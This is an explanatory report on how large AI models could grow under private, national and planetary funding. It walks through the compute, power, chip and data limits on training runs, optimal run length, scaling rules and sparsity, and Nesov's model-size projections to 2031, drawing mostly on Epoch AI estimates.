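# How large could AI models become? Compute growth under private investment, a national effort and a planetary commitment

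## What are the three futures, and how is the size of an AI model measured?

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers. Developers find good values for those numbers by passing huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers a little at each step. This process is called training. For years, the most dependable way to get a better model has been to train a longer list of numbers on more data with more chips. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, attribute a growing part of recent improvement to techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power on each answer. They also find that bigger initial training runs still help.

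How large AI models could become depends on chips and electricity, which cost money. It therefore also depends heavily on who pays, what share of an economy's output they can spend, and whether all the computing power ("compute") can be used for one project.

In a *market-bounded future*, private investors pay until they no longer expect to earn the money back. This is roughly the present arrangement. Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that tracks the growth of AI. On its *AI data centers* page, Isabel Juniewicz calculated that spending on data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. According to Epoch AI, five rival companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and none of them can use the others' machines without renting them.

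In a *national-effort future*, one government directs a large share of national output to AI and pools the country's compute. Taxes and public borrowing can pay for things that no investor would fund, so the limit becomes what the economy can build and the public will tolerate. States at war have devoted far more than 1.4% of output to a single purpose. Pooling also lets one training run use chips that were previously split among several competitors.

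In a *planetary-commitment future*, most of the world's economies devote a large share of their output and energy to computing, and they share at least part of the resulting computing power across borders. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so extending an American effort to the whole world at the same share of output would multiply spending by only about four. Any further increase would have to come from spending a larger share of output or building for longer.

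These labels are for convenience and aren't an established classification. They group estimates that different authors made separately, for different purposes and on different assumptions. The boundaries between them also aren't sharp. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes an aggressive scenario in which private investors pay about $1 trillion for a single computing cluster by 2030, roughly 3% of a year's American output. That would be as large as a national effort but under private control. A government can also do much to expand computing through cheap loans and quick permits while companies stay in charge.

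### The units

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI describes as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low numerical precision now common in AI work. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need nearly three days to do what one H100 can do in a second. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. A Google TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3.

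The small raised number in 10¹⁵ is the number of zeros after the 1. Each extra zero is one *order of magnitude*, a factor of ten. Driving across town is about one order of magnitude faster than walking, and flying in a jet is a little over two orders of magnitude faster than walking. Estimates of future AI compute often differ by several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two seldom matters much to the argument.

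*Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. FLOP/s measures the rate of computation, so a slow cluster running for a long time can do as much training compute as a fast one running briefly. By convention, the term covers only the final run that produces the model, not the experiments beforehand. Under this convention, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5.

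*Parameters* are the numbers that software adjusts when training a model, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters at any moment, and these are called the *active* parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model contains 896 specialised blocks, known as experts, and routes each piece of text through 16 of them. Its *sparsity*, the ratio of total to active parameters, is about 27.

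Those pieces of text are *tokens*, the units of text or other data that a model processes or produces. In English, a token is often something like a syllable or a short word.

*Inference* is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. Developers train a model once, then need more compute for inference as its use grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at around a billion users, with roughly half of its 2025 compute going to inference and the rest to research and training.

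People often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts, and one watt for one second is one joule of energy. A microwave oven draws the same power whether it runs for ten seconds or ten minutes, but the longer run uses sixty times the energy. By Epoch AI's estimate, a single chatbot query takes less energy than running the microwave for ten seconds, while the world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts (billions of watts), comparable to New York state. Either figure alone gives a poor idea of AI's electricity use. In training, the available power limits how many chips can run at once, and the total energy used determines the electricity bill.

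### Three meanings of "largest"

"The largest AI" could mean the model with the most training compute or the one with the most parameters. It could also mean the most compute in operation, which measures a company's whole fleet of chips, including those that run experiments and serve customers.

Two models can rank in one order by parameter count and the opposite order by training compute. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Kimi K2 has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama, but Llama took nearly thirteen times as much compute to train. Epoch AI calculates 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for Llama, while the usual rate of about six FLOP per active parameter per token gives about 3×10²⁴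 FLOP for Kimi K2.

Ranking developers by fleet size can reverse the order again. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run with a public estimate. Yet of the five leading developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI probably had the least compute in use, about 615,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had the most by the central estimate, about 1.74 million, but its range overlaps so heavily with Google DeepMind's that their order is very uncertain.

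Training compute is the best single measure of how large a model can get. A developer can raise the parameter count with fairly little extra compute by adding experts, most of which each token skips, whereas every FLOP of training needs a chip and electricity. The size of a developer's chip fleet limits how much compute it could put into one run and determines how many copies of the finished model can work at the same time.

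### AI compute in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2×10²⁵. The record therefore rose about 25-fold in a little over two years. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because it rests largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". It is also old, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and the leading companies have released several generations of models since then, usually without publishing their training compute. Someone has very likely passed 5×10²⁶ already, but the public record doesn't show who or by how much.

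Most figures of this kind are estimates for the same reason. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 labels each number by how far to trust it, and a few entries give the flavour:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Training hardware and duration | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
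| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | Parameter count and dataset size | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10²⁶ | Guesswork from earlier models; perhaps 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6×10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and company statements | High precision |

The benchmark method estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores, using a curve that Epoch AI's researchers fitted to models whose training compute they knew. When they tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the method gave 4.6×10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10²⁴. They did not use the method for "reasoning" models, which spend extra compute working out each answer, because those models' scores may relate differently to training compute.

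Public information on parameter counts is even patchier. Kimi K3's count of 2.8 trillion is public because Moonshot released the model itself. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in April 2026 that SpaceXAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, and the company had still not released it as of early December 2026.

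The best recent figure for the world as a whole comes from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, who reported on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in October 2026 that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI figure, 3.3-fold a year, measures growth in the total capacity in operation rather than in quarterly additions. It starts in 2022, so it includes the rush after ChatGPT, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in a year. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

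These totals are estimates too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold a total of about 422,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000.

The largest single sites have grown faster than the world total. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the size of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 led in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and by June 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000. Few operators disclose their chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them mostly from satellite images, permits and power capacity. It expects its estimate for a record holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure four times in five. The growth rate is less certain because it is based on only a handful of record-breaking sites. The central estimate is 3.3-fold a year,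 and when Epoch AI added plausible errors to the data, the results mostly fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold.

Prometheus has since lost the record. In the June projection, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and by November Epoch AI was describing it as the world's largest. A training run would not necessarily use the whole site. SpaceXAI also supplies computing power from Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic, under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to 凤凰网.

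Even the largest training runs use a small fraction of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025. Running together at peak speed, those chips could have repeated all of Grok 4's training in about three and a half hours. Nobody could link them all, and real training runs well below peak speed, but the comparison gives some idea of how much pooling chips might increase the compute available for training.

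Private developers are closing that gap by taking a larger share of total compute. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share that a single run needs will roughly double every year. Epoch AI's Josh You argued in May 2026 that the top developers could hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, and that their growth would then depend on how fast the industry can make chips. Capital expenditure on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and he thought that speeding up production from there would take "dramatic economic changes".

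## How do investment, power and efficiency set the largest possible training run?

Training compute depends on how fast a cluster of chips works and how long it runs. Money, electricity and the supply of chips each limit the speed, and the tightest of these limits sets the largest possible run for a given duration.

### The three limits

*Money limit = hardware spending × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × run length*

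Hardware spending here means the chips and the servers, switches and cables around them. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, with analysis by Epoch AI, gives 30–40% for most large runs. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they often sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

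*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, prices an H100 at about $30,000, so a billion dollars would buy about 33,000. At 35% utilisation, they would perform about 2×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-4. The total cost would be higher because $30,000 covers only the chip.

*Power limit = available power × energy efficiency × run length*

Energy efficiency (η) is the number of useful FLOP per joule of electricity. A chip's specifications overstate it. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a peak speed of 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 2.8×10¹² FLOP per joule. But the rest of the server raises the power draw to 1,275 watts per chip, according to EPRI, and cooling and other overheads raise it to about 1,500. At 35% utilisation, the chip therefore delivers around 4.7×10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule, a sixth of the figure implied by its specifications.

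A real training run had similar efficiency. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which Epoch AI estimates needed 27 megawatts of capacity. Dividing the model's 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP by the energy 27 megawatts supplies in 72 days gives about 2.3×10¹¹ FLOP per joule. That is half the figure above because Meta used 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit ones.

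*Chip limit = number of chips that can be made × useful speed per chip × run length*

Useful speed is peak speed times utilisation. If all 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 trained one model for 100 days at 35% utilisation, they would perform about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. Factories can't increase the supply of chips quickly, and making the processors isn't always the bottleneck. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's expected output of two million H100s would take only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor.

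All three formulas assume that twice as many chips do twice as much work. This holds only up to a point, because the chips must combine their results after each training step before starting the next. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap runs between 3×10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP on 2024 hardware, thousands of times larger than any known run. Distance between data centres adds little delay. Given enough bandwidth, synchronising them around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would take about a tenth of a second per step, so "available power" can mean the combined supply of several distant sites.

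### A worked example: 150 megawatts for 100 days

Suppose a developer wants a training run of 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, about two and a half times Grok 4's, in a data centre that achieves 10¹² useful FLOP per joule. That efficiency is about twice the H100 figure above. It is also slightly higher than the same calculation gives for Nvidia's next chip, the B200, which EPRI rates as 62% more efficient than the H100.

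1.3×10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹² FLOP per joule = 1.3×10¹⁵ joules

1.3×10¹⁵ joules ÷ 8.64×10⁶ seconds (100 days) ≈ 1.5×10⁸ watts, or 150 megawatts

xAI's Colossus had the same peak capacity when the company trained Grok 3 there, with about a third as much compute. The energy comes to roughly 360 million kilowatt-hours. At 8.7 cents each, the price that Epoch AI gives for data centres, the electricity would cost about $31 million.

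The hardware costs far more. The run needs 1.5×10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, so at 35% utilisation the chips need a combined peak speed of 4.3×10²⁰ FLOP/s. Nvidia sells its leading chips in racks of 72. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates of $7.8 million for a rack of the new Rubin chips and about $4 million for a rack of the previous generation. Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the Rubin rack a training speed of 2.5×10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. The speed roughly halves at 8 bits, so the developer would need about 340 Rubin racks, costing $2.7 billion. If each older chip runs at about the B200's speed, the developer would need some 1,300 of the older racks, costing around $5.3 billion. The Rubin racks would probably also need less than 150 megawatts.

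The developer keeps the chips after the run, so their purchase price overstates the cost of this one model. Renting enough H100s for the run would cost about $1 billion at $2 an hour each, a rate Epoch AI treats as typical of 2024.

Suppose the developer buys the older racks for $5.3 billion and has a 150-megawatt connection. If it doubles its hardware budget but keeps the same chips and connection, the run doesn't get bigger, because there is no electricity for the extra racks. Power can limit the run even though the electricity costs less than a hundredth as much as the hardware.

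### How much compute goes into one run

A run reaches these ceilings only if one developer has every available chip and uses them all for it. The size of a developer's largest run therefore also depends on its share of the world's compute and the fraction of that share it uses for the run. In 2024 Epoch AI guessed that these might be as high as 33% and 80%, which multiply to 26% of the world's compute.

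Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, points to a much smaller share, estimating that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and the total was probably still under half with the leading AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. These estimates are uncertain partly because it is unclear how long chips take to go from sale to use. Of the chips sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents would have been running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

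Companies also don't use all their chips to develop leading models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and adverts that people see.

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the leaders' share could grow with two hypothetical developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the world total. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

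Final training runs take up a small part of a company's compute budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of all the models it released. The figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI spent nearly $2 billion more on inference, so final runs made up about 7% of its total compute spending that year.

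These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of actual FLOP was probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and excluding those models lowers it to about 12%.

An annual average also doesn't show how much of its compute a developer can concentrate on one run for a few months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, so OpenAI probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the run. GPT-4.5 would then have used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's compute. If a developer with 10–15% of the world's compute used the same share, it would put about 2–8% of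 the world total into one model, at most a third of Epoch AI's earlier guess of 26%.

Inference will probably keep that fraction well below 100%. A developer can train a model more so that it needs less computation per answer, or train it less and use more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes from this trade-off that developers should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference. The guess of 80% for training combined that rule with rapid growth. A company that serves one model while training another with four times the compute would use four-fifths of its chips for training. OpenAI's research used only about half of its compute in 2025, and that half includes all its experiments, so the share for training was far below 80%.

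### Why runs last months and not years

Chips and algorithms keep improving during a long training run, and a competitor that starts later can use the better ones from the beginning. Developers therefore have a reason to limit run length, even though it appears in all three formulas and a long enough run could apparently train a model of any size.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, T, and must choose a date, S, on which to buy its chips and start. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the total by the deadline is proportional to

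e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The product is greatest when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run is one divided by the rate of progress.

If only hardware improves, at an estimated rate of 0.281 a year (a doubling about every two and a half years), the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. Including better algorithms cuts it to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget also grows while it waits, the best length falls to 6.5 months. A developer that can add newly bought chips to a run in progress has less reason to wait for money, so its best length is about ten months.

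Epoch AI has since updated the calculation, assuming that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, which together make a dollar about four times as productive each year. A developer with two years until its deadline could start now and get 24 months of work at today's productivity. If it waited a year, it would have only 12 months but four times the productivity, so it would get twice as much done. Under these assumptions, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

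Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, compared the theory with 95 past runs. The average run used a type of chip that was about two and a half years old. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Even so, no run in the data lasted longer than six months, and the study found most of the theory's upper bounds plausible. In a reply, Epoch AI conceded that developers mostly weigh the benefit of further training against the customers and attention they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year. The theory is therefore still a reasonable guide to the maximum length of a run.

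Training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI projects that they will reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute. If progress in chips and algorithms fell to half its present rate, however, the limit would double to about 17 months.

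### Why the inputs depend on one another

A chip order that is large compared with world production changes the chips' price, efficiency and delivery date, which a small buyer can treat as fixed.

In *GATE*, each unit of compute costs more as world investment grows, because suppliers can't expand smoothly. Something like this is already happening. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of a rise of about 30% in chip rental prices in 2026. The memory in a Rubin rack costs about $2 million, more than five times as much as in the previous rack, though that is partly because the new rack contains more of it. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the investment bank Bernstein expects memory prices to rise further. At $9.1 million a rack, the Rubin hardware in the worked example would cost $3.1 billion instead of $2.7 billion.

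Spending also pays for research that makes later computing cheaper. *GATE* includes this effect for both hardware and software. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs help only when new chips are bought.

More efficient chips don't necessarily reduce the demand for power. EPRI estimates growth in a training run's power demand by dividing growth in compute by growth in run length and in chip efficiency. If compute grows fourfold each year, while runs become 1.26 times as long and chips 1.4 times as efficient, power demand rises about 2.3-fold a year. EPRI warns that these rates aren't independent, because a developer short of electricity may respond to a more efficient chip by training a bigger model.

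Then there is the wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each scale of investment takes to produce working compute:

| Main task | Developer's compute investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
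| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. These waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, when the trend would otherwise produce it, to around 2035. They are rough averages, and a determined company can move faster. xAI, for example, built Colossus in 122 days.

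A company that can afford power plants for its chips may still wait years for them. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips. Gas turbines have become much more expensive since. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expects them to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price, and says they make up 20–30% of the cost of an efficient gas plant. That implies $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt for the whole plant, or roughly $3,400 to $5,100 per H100. A company that pays $30,000 for each chip can afford this, but a large turbine ordered now takes about five years to arrive, according to Utility Dive, and a new transmission line typically takes about ten. Over a year or two, extra spending mostly raises the price of chips and turbines that manufacturers would have made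 anyway.

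## How large a model can a given amount of compute produce?

A developer can use the same number of FLOP to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text, and the best result lies somewhere in between.

### From compute to parameters

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more. Liu (2023), in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, uses the standard approximation:

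*Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The best-known rule for dividing compute between the two comes from Google DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained several hundred language models and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They found that parameters and tokens should grow almost equally as compute grows. The usual short form is 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model that the team built with it. A model with N parameters then needs 20N tokens, so

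compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(compute ÷ 120)

Because of the square root, 100 times the compute gives only 10 times the parameters. The other factor of ten goes into data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 10³¹ | 290 trillion | 5.8 quadrillion |
| 10³³ | 2.9 quadrillion | 58 quadrillion |

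In 2022 the rule broke with earlier practice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of that size should be trained with 4.4×10²⁴ FLOP, about fourteen times as much.

The lower rows of the table extrapolate the rule far beyond its evidence, since training Chinchilla itself took only about 6×10²³ FLOP. DeepMind fitted its data in several ways. In one fit, the best parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.5, and in another, to the power 0.45. With Liu's constants, the two fits differ by a factor of less than three at Chinchilla's scale. At 10³³ FLOP, the first gives 3.2 quadrillion parameters and the second about 420 trillion.

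Newer studies have also changed the ratio. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models for *Predictable Scale* and concluded that 20 tokens per parameter is right only for runs of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. Above that, the best ratio rises steadily. In their formula, called Farseer, the benefit of extra data depends on model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula treats it as the same for all sizes. When they used small models to predict the results of larger ones, including one with 25 billion parameters, Farseer was off by 0.5% on average and the Chinchilla formula by 2.7%. But 25 billion parameters is less than a hundredth of the size of the model in the table's first row, so Farseer is better evidence that the ratio rises than for any particular ratio at 10²⁷ FLOP.

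One measurement comes from a much larger project. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3.1 405B, at 4×10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Slowdown After 2028* by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. With r tokens per parameter, the formula for the parameter count becomes N = √(compute ÷ 6r). Doubling r from 20 to 40 therefore cuts the parameter count by only about 30%, from 2.9 trillion to 2.0 trillion at 10²⁷ FLOP.

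Developers also have a commercial reason to build smaller models than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that once inference makes up much of the spending on a model, developers save money by training a smaller one on more tokens. Meta took this approach with Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version used far more training compute than the Llama 2 version of the same size.

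### Why sparse models have more parameters

The figure of 6 FLOP per parameter applies only to active parameters. Kimi K3's 2.7 trillion inactive parameters, for example, take up memory but add very little arithmetic. A developer with plenty of memory can therefore make a model's total parameter count much larger than the table suggests.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, measured how this sparsity changes the best model. Their team at Apple trained models in which 0% to 98% of the experts were inactive for a given token, using up to 10²¹ FLOP. At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best ones had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and more training tokens. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute to process, so the same budget covers more text, and the larger total gives the model more capacity to learn from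 it.

Nesov estimates from their graphs that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times as high at a sparsity of 8 as in a model with no inactive parameters, and about six times as high at a sparsity of 30. Multiplying Meta's 40 by these ratios gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. At a sparsity of 30, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would then produce a model with 8.3 trillion active parameters and 250 trillion in total. That is nearly nine times the total in the table, and the model would need 2 quadrillion tokens instead of 580 trillion. The figure of 240 combines a measurement at 4×10²⁵ FLOP with another at 10²¹ or less, and nobody has published a test of it at the scale of today's largest runs.

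Abnar and colleagues found that when memory fixes the total number of parameters, there is a best sparsity, which falls as compute grows. In that case, a developer with more compute should use more of the parameters for each token. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss.

Communication between chips also limits how sparse a model can usefully be. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a formula to models with up to 79 billion parameters at Amazon. When they counted only FLOP, the best design was always the sparsest they considered, with 98.5% of parameters inactive, or a sparsity of about 67. They then worked out what four servers of Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. Very sparse models spend more time sending tokens between experts on different chips, which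 lowers utilisation. Beyond a sparsity of about 25, the servers could not finish the planned training in time, and a less sparse model got a lower loss.

### Nesov's estimate to 2031

Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate model sizes from these factors. He works out how large a model the hardware can serve at a reasonable speed, and then how large a model developers will have the compute and data to train.

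Serving speed depends on how fast chips can read the model's parameters from memory, which they must do to produce a token. Because chips serve many users at once, they read nearly all the experts on every pass. In Liu's example, a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters fills 2 terabytes. An A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100, reads 1.6 terabytes a second, so even if the model fitted on one chip, each pass would take 1.3 seconds and a user would get 46 tokens a minute.

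Splitting the model over many chips helps because they can all read their parts of it at once. This works well only among chips with very fast links, such as the 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. A model too big for one rack has to run as a pipeline, in which the first rack computes the early layers and passes the result to the next. Because the racks work in turn, their reading times add up.

Nesov assumes a target of 80 tokens a second. He also assumes that software which guesses several tokens ahead makes generation three times as fast, so each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. Half of the memory holds parameters and half holds the stored record of users' conversations. If a rack takes t milliseconds to read its whole memory, a pass through n racks takes

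t × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Nvidia's GB200 rack reads its memory in 24 milliseconds (t). A pipeline of two racks takes 36 milliseconds, which is just fast enough, while three racks take 48, which is too slow. Two racks have almost 28 terabytes of memory, half of it for parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, that half can hold about 27 trillion parameters. The next generation, Rubin, reads its memory in 13 milliseconds, so a pipeline can have four racks. Nvidia also plans a much larger rack, called Kyber, which Nesov expects to hold 110 terabytes. Four Kyber racks could serve a model with 442 trillion parameters.

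To estimate training compute, he assumes three-month runs at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. In his projection, the power needed for the largest run rises from 0.3 gigawatts for a 2026 model to 11 gigawatts for a 2031 model, which assumes developers will get a great deal of electricity and many chips that they don't yet have.

The supply of training data also affects model size. Nesov assumes that 200 trillion different tokens are available, perhaps half of them text. When a model needs more, he assumes the developer repeats the data and enlarges the model by the same factor. For the 2028 model, a run of 2×10²⁸ FLOP at 240 tokens per active parameter would need 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the assumed supply. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the developer makes 2.1 passes over the data and trains a model 2.1 times as large, with 7.9 trillion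 active parameters. At a sparsity of 30, the model has 240 trillion parameters in total.

| Model year | Training compute (FLOP) | Sparsity | Active parameters (trillions) | Total parameters (trillions) | Passes over the data | Largest total the hardware can serve (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3 | 10 | 1 | 20–27 |
| 2027 | 6×10²⁷ | 8 | 3.8 | 30 | 1.3 | 83 |
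| 2028 | 2×10²⁸ | 30 | 7.9 | 240 | 2.1 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8×10²⁸ | 30 | 22 | 650 | 2.9 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 30 | 26 | 790 | 3.1 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2×10²⁹ | 30 | 48 | 1,400 | 3.9 | At least 2,900 |

By this estimate, memory was a serious obstacle only in 2024. The best model for that year's compute would have had 4.2 trillion parameters, but servers then could handle little more than 1 trillion. From 2028 on, training compute limits model size.

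The figure for 2026 is plausible, since it matches the 10-trillion-parameter model that SpaceXAI was training in April 2026, according to Musk. Compute explains only part of the jump to 240 trillion two years later. Fifteen times the compute gives about four times the parameters. The switch from a sparsity of 8 to 30 multiplies the total by about 2.7, after allowing for the extra data that sparse models need, and the shortage of data multiplies it by another 2.1. If developers kept a sparsity of 8 until 2031, the same method would give about 450 trillion parameters that year instead of 1.4 quadrillion.

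The gain in ability would also be smaller than the parameter counts suggest. One comment under the post estimates that the 2028 model would have perhaps 20 times the effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) of the 2026 model. Another estimates its price at about $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The cost of reading input depends mostly on active parameters, which rise sixfold, while chips get cheaper per FLOP. Nesov treats his figures as a likely minimum because extra inactive parameters cost little until they no longer fit in memory, so a developer has little reason to stay far below that point.

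Other comments challenge the inputs:

- One reader argues that Nesov should use Farseer, in which the best number of tokens per parameter keeps rising with compute. That would mean smaller models and an earlier data shortage. Nesov replies that Farseer's experiments stopped at about 3×10²¹ FLOP, and that he expects the ratio to stay fairly stable.
- The same reader points to research in which a token of code lowers loss a couple of times less than a token of ordinary language. A large share of code in the data would then change how many tokens a model needs.
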